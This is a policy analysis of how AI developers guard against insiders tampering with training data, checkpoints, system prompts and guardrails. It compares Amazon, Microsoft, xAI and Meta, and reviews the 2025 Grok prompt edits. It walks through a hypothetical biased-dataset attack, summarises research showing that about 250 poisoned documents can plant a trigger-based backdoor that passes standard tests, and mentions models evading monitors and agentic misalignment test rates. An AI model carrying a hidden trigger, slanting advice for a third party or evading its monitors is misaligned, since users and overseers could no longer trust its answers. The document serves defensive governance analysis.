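Microsoft has the broadest reporting channel. Employees can report concerns about the framework or about AI governance in general, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft says it protects them from retaliation. A suspicious change to training data would be in scope, though the framework does not mention such changes.

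Meta is still developing its reporting protocol, which will allow anonymous reports and cover breaches of the framework and serious dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. Meta also promises to protect employees who "decline to engage in unlawful conduct". This could help an engineer who refuses a manager's order to tamper with a model, but many forms of tampering may not be clearly unlawful, particularly when the person giving the order has authority over the model.

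The weak point in Meta's reporting process is that an employee who suspected its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk would be reporting to that person. Meta says that both officers and its internal governance function will ultimately receive every report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to share such reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but makes an exception for any officer or director whom a report accuses. Meta mentions no such exception, but could still add one before the protocol is final.

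xAI promised in August 2025 that it would let employees report breaches of its framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It also said that employees could take "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. Neither promise was well suited to tampering. The framework had no rule against an insider altering Grok, so there might have been no breach to report, and a hidden behavior that waits for a trigger is hardly an imminent threat.

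xAI's June 2026 text omits both promises and does not mention retaliation. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of an incident and mentions anonymous reporting channels as one possible part of monitoring after release. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, had sued the company earlier that month. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety. That would have been within weeks of the August promise. Nothing public connects the lawsuit with the new wording.

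xAI's employees have not lost all protection. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and obliges large developers to give them an anonymous channel. An engineer who prepares training data may not belong to that group, which is one reason a broader promise in a framework would be valuable.

Amazon's framework describes no whistleblower channel. It refers to a "see something, say something" culture and a "no blame" principle. These encourage people to admit mistakes and report odd events, but they do not give an engineer a place to take a complaint about a vice president.

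### AI models as insiders

Since late 2025, the word "insider" has also been applied to AI systems. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) had already argued that organizations would need protection from AI systems that hold a position of trust and cause harm, much as they do from disloyal staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes a similar case about government agencies, where a model whose goals differ from its developer's could pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider's.

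Microsoft has moved toward treating AI models as a possible threat. Its *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some AI agents might turn against the organizations using them, but still advised treating AI "as a teammate, not a threat". In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told companies to "trust the model the least" and proposed seven rules, including an emergency brake, according to Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026). He also asked for tamper-proof activity logs and independent audits, as Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* reported.

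This advice does not extend Microsoft's framework. The framework dates from February and lists "insider threats" beside cybercrime groups, so the term most naturally refers to people. Nadella was addressing companies that use AI models, and said they should not simply rely on model makers' assurances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). A customer who followed the advice would limit the damage from a secretly altered model, even without knowing about the alteration, but the developer's employees could still alter the model just as easily. Nadella's tamper-proof logs for models are also stricter than any commitment on staff in Microsoft's framework.

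Similarly, Meta plans to test whether a model can disable or corrupt the systems that monitor it without being caught, but it describes no test of whether an employee could do the same.

The two kinds of insider can also work together. An engineer might direct an AI agent to write a change and then approve it, in which case two parties would have taken part but only one human would have made any decisions. Amazon's two-person rule presumably requires two humans, but it does not specify whether an agent can count as one of the two. Amazon wrote the rule in February 2025, when agents did far less of this work.

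## Control over changes to training data, code and checkpoints

A two-person rule works only if the second person reviews each change at a fixed point. In ordinary software that point is the commit, when an engineer submits changed files to a shared repository and a colleague reads them before they take effect. Training needs several such points, because the finished weights depend on the data, the settings and the particular run as well as on the code. Of the four developers, only Amazon describes reviews of changes in its framework, and only for changes to code. Microsoft and xAI cite outside standards that include change control but let each company decide which changes it covers.

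### What change control over training involves

Training code includes the programs that select and mix the data and those that score a model's answers, so a reviewer who reads every commit can catch many kinds of tampering. Datasets are harder to review because they are often too large for a code repository. The code then contains only a file's address, and an engineer can replace the file without changing the code that reviewers read. A company can prevent unreviewed replacements by putting the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, in the code. Changing even one word changes the hash, and the training program then rejects the file until someone commits the new hash and a colleague approves it.

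The reviewer also needs a record of where the data came from, showing who or what produced each batch of examples, when, and who has edited it since. Three hundred new examples with no customer request, contractor or generating program listed as their source would stand out in that record, even if each one read well.

An engineer could still get clean code and data approved and then train with different versions. To prevent this, the system that starts training jobs can check that the code version and data hashes match the approved ones, and hold the job until someone other than the submitter releases it.

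When the run ends, the same system can digitally sign the checkpoint together with a list of the code and data that went into it. Engineers must not have access to the signing key, or someone could edit a checkpoint and sign it again. If the company deploys only signed checkpoints, it knows which run produced the weights and that nobody has edited them since. The signature doesn't show whether anyone had manipulated the training data, so it gives little assurance without the earlier reviews. All these steps also leave entries in a log, which is useful to investigators only if the people whose actions it records cannot edit it.

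Applying controls this thorough to every run would slow research badly. Researchers start many experimental runs that never lead to a product, and they would have to wait for a second approval on each. A company could reasonably reserve the strict rules for runs whose output may reach customers or help to train later models, as long as nobody can turn an experimental checkpoint into a product without putting it through the same reviews.

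### Amazon's reviews of data and code

Amazon lists a "rigorous data review process" among its current safety measures, intended to "identify and redact data that could give rise to unsafe behaviors" at various stages of training. This kind of review looks for harmful content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. It might catch a crude attempt at poisoning, such as a batch of examples that teach a model to write malware. But an example that recommends one supplier over another contains nothing unsafe, and reviewers would notice the bias only by comparing many examples and checking who wrote them. Amazon does not say whether its reviewers do this or whether the engineer who supplies the data may also review it.

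Amazon's rule on permission groups and hardware tokens is broader. It applies to anyone who would "access or operate on any model systems or data", which, read naturally, covers training data and training jobs as well as weights. But someone who meets these requirements can apparently make a change alone.

Amazon describes a fairly complete system for controlling code changes in its appendix. Besides the two-person rule for check-ins, a central team builds and operates the repositories, the review and testing tools, and the isolated environments where programs are compiled. This probably stops an engineer on a model team from switching off the review requirement. Automated tools check the code for errors, and for some critical components, such as encryption and authorization, they also check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Amazon rejects any update to those components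 that fails its proof. This kind of proof could not rule out a biased dataset, because nobody can precisely specify everything an honest model would say.

Amazon automates the release of software updates, which reduces the need for people to work directly on live machines. It can also roll an update back if something unexpected happens. Rollback is a good remedy for a fault that appears quickly, but a model with a planted bias would work normally for almost everyone, so the people watching the release would have no reason to reverse it.

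Two other measures concern different threats, though they look relevant. Amazon trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers, but an employee would add examples during Amazon's own training. Amazon also keeps enhanced logs of network traffic, which can show that data left a system but not that someone rewrote a file inside it.

Microsoft's framework has no comparable description of code or data review. xAI mentions "reviews of training data", along with web searches and expert interviews, as a way to gather information about a risk. Such a review could find doctored examples by chance, but xAI does not require one before training on the data.

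### The standards Microsoft cites

In its security chapter, Microsoft cites "existing best practice defined in leading standards", including SP 800-53, SP 800-218 and SOC 2, but does not firmly commit to following any of them.

The most detailed of the three is SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Under its basic control for changes, an organization decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposed change of those types, and approves or rejects it after considering the effects on security. It also documents its decisions and keeps records of the changes. A second control limits who may make changes, and a third requires an analysis of each change's effects before it is made.

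NIST adds optional enhancements, several of which would suit training well:

- Automated tools block a change until the designated approvers have agreed to it.
- Staff test a change in a separate environment and look for flaws, including "intentional malice".
- The organization periodically looks back over past changes for unauthorized ones.
- Under dual authorization, a change "cannot occur unless two qualified individuals approve and implement" it. NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder.

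Dual authorization over training data would be almost exactly the control that the frameworks lack, but citing the NIST catalog does not commit a company to it. NIST recommends sets of controls, called baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high importance. In the listing by Open Security Architecture, an online reference, automated enforcement of access restrictions is in the high baseline, while dual authorization is in none. A company could therefore adopt the whole high baseline without dual authorization. The basic change control involves a reviewing body, such as a change advisory board, but does not explicitly bar the person who makes a change from also approving it.

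It is also unclear whether the catalog's change control extends to training data. The organization chooses which changes to control, and NIST gives hardware, software, firmware and configuration settings as examples of what may change. NIST also notes that development and test configurations require "greater flexibility" than live ones. This makes sense for ordinary software, because a review before release can catch changes that were missed earlier. But a model acquires its behavior in the development environment, and by release there is no readable code where a reviewer could find the alteration.

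SP 800-53 also calls for organizations to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to software and information, though each organization again chooses what to check. A separate control protects logs against editing and deletion.

SP 800-218, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, has a practice meant to prevent unauthorized changes to code, "both inadvertent and intentional", which includes changes by insiders. The required task is to store code so that only authorized people and tools have access. Tracking every change to an individual account, signing commits and having the code's owner approve changes are only examples, and NIST states that an organization need not follow any of them. The owner-approval example covers changes that others make to the code, but not the owner's own changes. The practice applies to "all forms of code", and the framework was not written with training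 data in mind.

Microsoft gives no version number for either NIST SP 800-53 or SP 800-218. NIST issued a minor update of SP 800-53 in August 2025, and its *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) is a draft revision of SP 800-218. The missing version numbers probably matter little for change control, because that control was already in the previous edition of SP 800-53 (CSF Tools, *CM-3*).

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under the change-management criterion, a company should authorize, document, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The mention of data makes this criterion more relevant to training than SP 800-53 in that respect. But the auditor examines only the system the company has put in scope, so a clean report on a cloud service provides no evidence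 about a training cluster outside that scope. Microsoft mentions its SOC 2 compliance in connection with "our products" but does not say that any report covers the training of its models.

### NIST's guidance for AI models

NIST has published a supplement that deals with training data directly. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extended the practice on tampering from code to "all forms of code and data". Their document, numbered SP 800-218A, calls on developers to:

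- protect all training and fine-tuning data from unauthorized modification, and continuously monitor their integrity;
- analyze data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using them, and verify their origin where it is known;
- monitor activity in training pipelines and changes to the registry where the developer keeps its models;
- protect weights with measures such as hashes, digital signatures and multi-party authorization;
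- test a model again after retraining it or adding a new source of data.

Booth and colleagues also recommend storing reward models separately from other models and from data. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so an insider who altered it could change what the other model learns without adding any training examples.

Even this guidance does not clearly put a second person in charge of data. It lists multi-party authorization as one suggested measure for weights, and it asks developers only to "consider" having a human examine the data. The document is "not a checklist", and organizations may leave out whatever does not suit them. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that, while developers can track versions of source code with established tools, the final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to track every step of collection and processing that led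 to them. They ask developers to document whatever the secure practices do not cover.

Microsoft cites SP 800-218 but not its supplement, SP 800-218A, and xAI cites neither. The supplement had been public for a year and a half by February 2026, so Microsoft could have named it if it wanted readers to expect these protections for data, though it could argue that citing SP 800-218 includes the supplement.

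### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft comes closer to covering training data in its Security Development Lifecycle, the set of practices its engineers follow when they build and review software. Microsoft (2026) announced on February 3, 2026, that it was extending the lifecycle to AI, in a blog post that the framework's security chapter links to. Microsoft writes there that training data and model weights "require protection equivalent to source code". It gives the example of a backdoor of the kind at issue here, in which an attacker poisons a login system's training data so that a picture of a raccoon with a monocle unlocks any account.

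If a second engineer approves every change to Microsoft's source code, equivalent protection would mean a second person for every change to training data as well. But the post does not describe how Microsoft protects source code, and the sentence comes from a passage about new threats rather than a list of requirements. Microsoft names six areas of new guidance:

- threat modeling
- monitoring of AI systems
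- protection of AI memory
- identity and access for agents
- model publishing
- shutdown mechanisms

None of the six items is specifically about training data, though threat modeling could cover poisoned data. The guidance on publishing could cover signed checkpoints and release approvals. Microsoft promised details in the following months.

Microsoft also uses automated controls and human security reviews to apply the lifecycle, according to its advice to security executives. It planned to add advanced AI models by April 22, 2026 to search for vulnerabilities, according to a notice republished as itelio's *Microsoft Security Exposure Management Secure Now*. More such checking should make it harder to hide malicious code in a training program, but it would not necessarily help with a biased dataset, which contains no software flaw.

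### xAI's confidentiality standard and audit

xAI bases its security standards on SP 800-171 Rev. 3 and supports them with SOC 2 Type II evaluations. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, derived SP 800-171 from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 by removing, among other things, controls that did not directly serve confidentiality.

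The remaining requirements still offer some protection against tampering. Ross and Pillitteri point out that many mechanisms protect both secrecy and integrity, and that the standard's requirements therefore address unauthorized modification as well as disclosure. One of the standard's 17 families of requirements covers configuration management. Truyo's *CM.L2-3.4.5*, a guide that follows the previous revision's numbering, describes a requirement that only qualified and authorized people may initiate changes to hardware, software or firmware. The standard probably doesn't require dual authorization, because the baseline it was derived from didn't include it.

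The requirement on separation of duties fits tampering better. It is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", and Ross and Pillitteri give the example that people who administer access should not also administer audits. Each organization decides which other duties to separate, so xAI could have different engineers prepare data and launch training runs, or have one engineer do both, and say in either case that it had followed the standard.

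The standard's scope is a bigger problem, because its requirements apply only to systems that handle the sensitive government information it protects, or that protect such systems. An organization may isolate those systems to keep the rest of its network out of scope. Most of the data xAI trains Grok on is presumably not sensitive government information. xAI cites the requirements in a document about AI models, so it may well apply them to its training systems voluntarily, but it does not say which systems it means.

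The SOC 2 evaluations are stronger evidence than a citation because an outside auditor has tested controls. A Type II report covers both the design of controls and whether they worked over a period of months. xAI does not say whether the audits covered the clusters where it trains Grok or only the services it sells to customers.

### A biased dataset from commit to deployment

Suppose an engineer wants the next model to recommend a particular contractor whenever a government office asks for purchasing advice. The engineer writes 300 examples and adds them to a fine-tuning set of 100,000. Each example is polite and accurate, and each presents the favored contractor as the best choice. It is uncertain whether 300 examples would be enough, but the engineer could add 3,000 in the same way.

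After the engineer submits the new file, Amazon requires a colleague to approve it if it counts as a code check-in. If the file is in separate data storage, the engineer may need only the usual permissions. A colleague who reviews the change might skim the 300 long examples and find nothing wrong, but with a record of their origin, the colleague would have good reason to ask who requested them.

The examples then have to be accepted into the training data. Amazon's review would probably pass them because they contain nothing unsafe. A developer that followed Booth and colleagues would also check for poisoning and verify the source, and would be more likely to notice that one contractor wins every comparison.

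Next, someone launches the run. Amazon requires two people for sensitive operations, which may or may not include this one. The run produces a checkpoint, and the team chooses it for release. A signature does not help here, because the checkpoint did come from the run that the company launched.

Before deployment, Amazon's central security reviewers must clear the model. At Microsoft and Meta, designated officers approve releases, while xAI names no approver. These reviewers and officers mainly consider what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, so they would learn of the 300 examples only if an earlier reviewer had flagged them or a test had exposed the bias.

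The table shows where each company's text calls for a second person. Amazon's entries for commits and security reviews describe current practice rather than a promise to continue it.

| Gate | Amazon | Microsoft | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Yes for code; unclear for data | Optional, by citation | A review by citation, if xAI includes such changes; second person not specified | None stated |
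| Acceptance of data | Review for unsafe content; second person not specified | Optional, by citation | None stated | None stated |
| Launch of the run | Unclear | Optional, by citation | Only if xAI chooses to separate these duties | None stated |
| Choice of checkpoint | Unclear | Optional, by citation | Only if xAI chooses to separate these duties | None stated |
| Deployment | Yes | Yes, after a deeper capability assessment | No approver named | Yes |

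A small update to a model already in use would be easier for the engineer. Microsoft considers fine-tuning substantial enough to prompt a new assessment only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the base model. For a base model that took 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so one pass through 100,000 examples of a thousand tokens each would take a trillion-parameter model about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than one five-thousandth of the threshold. Microsoft also assesses models covered by its framework at least every six months, but that assessment measures capability. Amazon re-evaluates deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities, which a preference for one contractor would not do.

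If a customer noticed the pattern eight months later, the company would need to find out which data had caused it and which later models had learned from the same set. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider storing their training data securely so that they can investigate such cases. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI do not promise in their frameworks to keep training data for this purpose. Amazon could quickly restore an earlier version of the model, but it could not be sure that version was unaffected without knowing when the examples entered the data.

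## Control over guardrails and system prompts

An employee can make a chatbot favor someone without retraining it. Before each answer, a program fills in details such as the date in the system prompt and adds the conversation so far. Filters check the model's input and output. Editing the system prompt, the program, or the filters can change what users read while leaving the weights identical to the ones the company tested.

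Edits to system prompts and guardrails are quick and take few resources. One new sentence in a system prompt can reach every user within minutes, and the person writing it does not need a computing cluster or access to the weights. Someone who controls a filter could exempt one account from the block on weapons questions, or add a politician's name to the blocked topics.

The best place to hide an instruction is the program that assembles the system prompt, because it can add a sentence for only some users. In December 2024 Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, discussed a security study which found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Outsiders could therefore plant instructions aimed at a particular person or country. An insider could do the same, and the result would work much like a backdoor but require no training.

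xAI's own tests suggest how much can depend on the prompt. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company calls instructions in the system prompt its "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception, and reports that they sharply reduced both deception and political bias. Grok 4 still lied on 43% of the questions in a test of honesty under pressure. In its framework of the same date, xAI accepted only rates below 50%. Deleting the honesty instruction might have pushed the model over that limit, though xAI does not give the rate without it.

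xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an automated audit in which some scenarios had system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of those scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4, and xAI attributes the increase to better instruction following. In a simpler test, with standard jailbreak text in the system prompt, Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request, so its training still gave some protection.

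Safety test results also depend on the system prompt. For the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI tested the model with the system prompt it used in its product. The results apply to the model and that prompt together, and may not hold if someone later edits the prompt.

### Amazon's protection of guardrails

Amazon promises security measures against unauthorized access to "model weights or guardrails". This is close to a tampering provision, because it covers an attacker who changes a safeguard without copying anything. It would also apply to an employee not authorized to work on the guardrails.

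The clause applies only above Amazon's critical capability thresholds, and only to guardrails that Amazon adds in response. Its purpose is to stop people from unlocking a dangerous ability, as an employee would by secretly disabling the filter on nerve-agent questions. An employee who added a rule to suppress criticism of a supplier would make the model serve the employee, but every safeguard would still work and no dangerous ability would become available.

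Amazon's guardrails could be useful to such an employee. Its moderation systems can "safely modify" prompts and outputs as well as block them, so whoever writes the rules can change what the model receives and what the user reads. Amazon also wants to use these systems to respond rapidly to new threats, which is sensible but means that some staff must be able to change the rules at short notice, when careful review is hardest. As with weights, the clause does not restrict engineers whose access is authorized.

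Amazon's framework does not mention system prompts. Its two-person rule for code check-ins would cover a prompt or filter rule stored in a code repository, but perhaps not one that staff edit through an internal settings page. Amazon's ability to roll back updates is more useful against edits to prompts and filter rules than against doctored training data, because restoring the old text removes the edit completely, though someone has to notice the edit first.

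### Grok's altered instructions in 2025

The best public evidence on prompt tampering comes from xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers publicly on X. In February 2025, days after the date on xAI's first draft framework, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Grok called Musk "a notable contender" and revealed the instruction.

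Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt, meaning to improve it, without checking with colleagues. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. According to The Decoder (2025), he called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said that xAI had reversed it once users reported it. If this account is right, one person could change a widely used chatbot's instructions, and xAI learned of the problem from its users.

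On May 14 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One began when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat printed the full statement, in which xAI admitted that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" and promised three remedies:

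- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, for bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did not explain how the person got around the review, and it named nobody. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it was also silent on what had happened to the staff involved. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" when users asked, but that is no evidence, since a chatbot has no special knowledge of its maker's internal affairs.

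Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed its published instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated, Czopek (2025) reported for PolitiFact. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk attributed the failure to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", CBS News reported.

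Four days later xAI gave a different cause, an update to code "upstream" of the bot that had gone live at about 11 p.m. on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said outdated code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. It blamed three lines of instructions in particular. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system.

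xAI also insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts*. That is only partly convincing. Willison quoted an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into such behavior. If so, the instructions set off the failure, but weak safety training made it possible.

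### Unauthorized edits and approved ones

Only the May edit was clearly tampering, because xAI had a review process and someone evaded it. The February edit also lacked approval, but Babuschkin said the employee meant well, and it is unclear whether any rule required them to ask. In July xAI published the instruction about politically incorrect claims, so that change was presumably approved. The code update seems to have been an accident. This assessment relies on xAI's own statements, because the company has not released internal records of who changed what.

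A technical block on unreviewed changes would have stopped the February edit, and the May edit too if nobody could bypass it. It might not have prevented the July failure, because a reviewer reading a code update may not realize that it brings old instructions back into use. To catch that, the company could use a program that assembles the complete instructions for sample conversations before each release and shows the reviewer every line that differs from the approved text.

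Review also does little to stop an edit that management wants. If xAI's leadership had ordered the February instruction, the edit would have been authorized, and Grok's users would have received the same slanted answers. Publishing the prompts was the only one of the three remedies that could restrain executives as well as employees, because it exposes edits whether or not they were approved.

A prompt change xAI made later in July 2025 shows how publication can work. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said and aligned its answer with his. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. Nobody appears to have told it to do this, so a model can defer to its owner without any tampering. xAI changed the prompt to require answers to come from "independent analysis" and published the change, so Willison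 could link to it and quote it.

### The remedies and xAI's frameworks

xAI has issued three frameworks since these incidents. All of them list system prompts among the safeguards against malicious use, as "high-priority instructions" that enforce the company's policy on refusing dangerous requests. None of them requires anyone to review a change to those instructions.

| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
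|---|---|---|---|
| Role of system prompts | Enforce refusals; tell models not to deceive users | Unchanged | Enforce refusals, "as appropriate" |
| Publication of prompts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Review of prompt changes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring | Public interaction with Grok on X | Adds real-time internal alerts and alerts from public comments on X | Keeps the alerts; adds reports from employees, users and others |

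The security standard that xAI cites in its June text includes control over configuration changes, but xAI does not say whether a prompt counts as configuration. The June text also lists events that may lead xAI to re-evaluate a model, such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. The list does not mention new system prompts, but it does include a material change in the basis for accepting the model's risks. A drastic prompt edit could count as such a change, but only if somebody recognized it as one.

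xAI could reply that a framework about catastrophes is the wrong place for rules about an offensive chatbot. In August 2025 it was mainly concerned with events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and no Grok post came close to that. But the company relies on the same kind of text to help prevent those catastrophes. Someone able to slip a political message into the prompt could probably also have deleted the instruction to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI had separate filters as a second barrier. For cyberattacks, xAI wrote in August that it relied on its refusal policy, which it enforced through training and the prompt, and xAI repeated this in December.

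In June xAI removed the statement that it uses the system prompt to tell models not to deceive, and replaced it with one about training them not to. If honesty now depends more on training, a prompt edit can do less damage to it. But the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, issued under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, describes system prompts that still steer the model toward honesty, with a particular focus on misuse involving weapons of mass destruction.

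Willison found that the three lines xAI blamed for the July failure had never appeared in the public repository where it had promised to publish its prompts. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand, called this "clearly not adequate", and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. Automatic publication would also make tampering harder to hide, because someone who secretly edits a prompt is unlikely to publish the edit voluntarily.

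xAI did restate the promise on August 20, 2025, but in the Grok 4 model card and not in the framework it issued that day. It covered only consumer products. xAI also sells access to its models to other businesses, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed passage that it places at the start of the system prompt for those customers, to remind the model of its safety policy. An edit to that passage could affect many companies' products at once, and the promise did not extend to it.

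The Grok 4.1 card of November 17, 2025 no longer included the statement about publishing prompts. A September 2026 copy of the company's GitHub page lists November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompt repository. SpaceXAI had updated several of its other repositories in August and September 2026. The old prompts are still online, but the company no longer appears to maintain the collection. It has released at least three new models since that update, including Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, and is unlikely to have used the same prompts for all of them.

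Of the remedies, monitoring is the best represented in the frameworks, though none of them mentions a dedicated team or round-the-clock cover. The July failure was an early test of the 24-hour monitoring team that xAI had promised less than two months before. xAI said that it noticed the bad responses on the morning of July 8, hours after the update went live, and that the update was active for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. That was slow given the promise, although the first offensive posts may have come some time after the update.

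The frameworks are also vague about what should happen once monitoring reveals a problem inside the company. In June xAI listed steps it may take in a critical incident, including revoking the accounts of users involved, shutting a system down and carrying out a post-mortem. The list omits suspending an employee's access and restoring the last approved prompt, so it is better suited to cases where a user misuses Grok than to cases where an employee alters it.

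### Incidents since 2025

In March 2026 X opened an investigation after Grok again produced racist and offensive posts, according to the OECD incident database entry *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The posts were responses to users' prompts, and the entry does not mention an unauthorized edit, so users probably provoked the model and its safeguards failed.

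There are no known public reports of a similar prompt edit at Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, or of another at xAI. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The February 2025 edit came to light because Grok readily revealed its instructions, and the May 2025 edit because Grok repeated the same message to thousands of people. A subtler instruction could go unnoticed for much longer in an assistant that answers in private and keeps its prompt secret.

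## Testing a finished model for planted behavior

If an insider gets an alteration past the reviewers, tests on the finished model are the developer's last chance to find it before release. The tests that all four developers promise in their frameworks could expose an alteration that changes behavior broadly, such as one that makes a model lie more often. They would probably miss a behavior that depends on a rare trigger, because none of the frameworks contains instructions to look for something a colleague has planted.

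### What the required tests look for

Amazon tests whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Microsoft first runs general benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, then tests for dangerous capabilities only in models that do well on them. In the second stage, testers try to draw out everything the model can do by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts or connecting it to tools. This stage measures abilities, so it would not expose a secret preference for one contractor.

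Two risks that Microsoft added in 2026 are more relevant: loss of control, which includes deceptive behavior that undermines human oversight, and a model's ability to distort people's beliefs or behavior at scale. A test for either might catch a model that slants its advice, but Microsoft was still researching how to test for both when it published the framework.

xAI tests for deception and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. These tests measure a model's dispositions, so they are better suited to finding a planted loyalty than tests of ability are. But a model that serves a third party need not flatter its users. It need not lie in the usual sense either, if doctored training data has led it to rate one contractor highest whenever anyone asks.

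Meta also tests dispositions, but its limits are generous. One example limit in its framework allows a model to take harmful actions in up to 50% of cases on a test called Agentic Misalignment. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, did so in 47.7% of cases. Its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, did so in 1.1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). An insider could therefore undo almost all of that improvement in the next model without exceeding the limit. Testers would notice the change only by comparing the two versions, which Meta does for many of its tests.

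Meta's framework also covers models that recognize when they are being tested, and models that evade or disable the systems monitoring them. To test for the second danger, testers give a model a main task and a competing side task, and check whether it can do both. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing noticeably worse on its main task. This result is some evidence against an elaborate secret agenda, such as sabotaging a program while appearing to repair it. A slanted recommendation is much simpler to carry out, because it is part of the answer the user asked for.

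| Developer | What the tests mainly measure | Adversary they assume | Alteration they might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Outside user | A general loss of safeguards |
| Microsoft | The same abilities, plus autonomy; loss of control and manipulation under study | Outside user, and in future the model itself | A general loss of safeguards |
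| xAI | Dangerous knowledge, deception and sycophancy | Outside user or the model itself | Frequent lying or flattery |
| Meta | Dangerous abilities, deception, awareness of tests and evasion of monitors | Outside user or the model itself | Frequent deception or harmful actions |

What testers try depends partly on the attacker they assume. For Muse Spark, Meta assumed "a user without access to model weights" and did not test malicious fine-tuning. Under its framework, Meta also considers people who retrain a model after it releases the weights. Both kinds of attack happen after Meta has finished the model, whereas an insider would have altered it before the testers received it.

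A small update might also not trigger a full assessment. Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk level after minor fine-tuning, even if this somewhat improves the model's dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning on a few thousand doctored examples would probably count as minor.

### Why a rare trigger passes

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

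The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are closer to what an insider might do. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to whether the attack worked, so a developer cannot rely on a large dataset to dilute a small number of doctored examples.

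The altered model also passed the kinds of tests a developer would normally run. It did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without the poison, and it still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. It usually refused even when the researchers used a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed the trigger almost correctly would usually have found nothing wrong.

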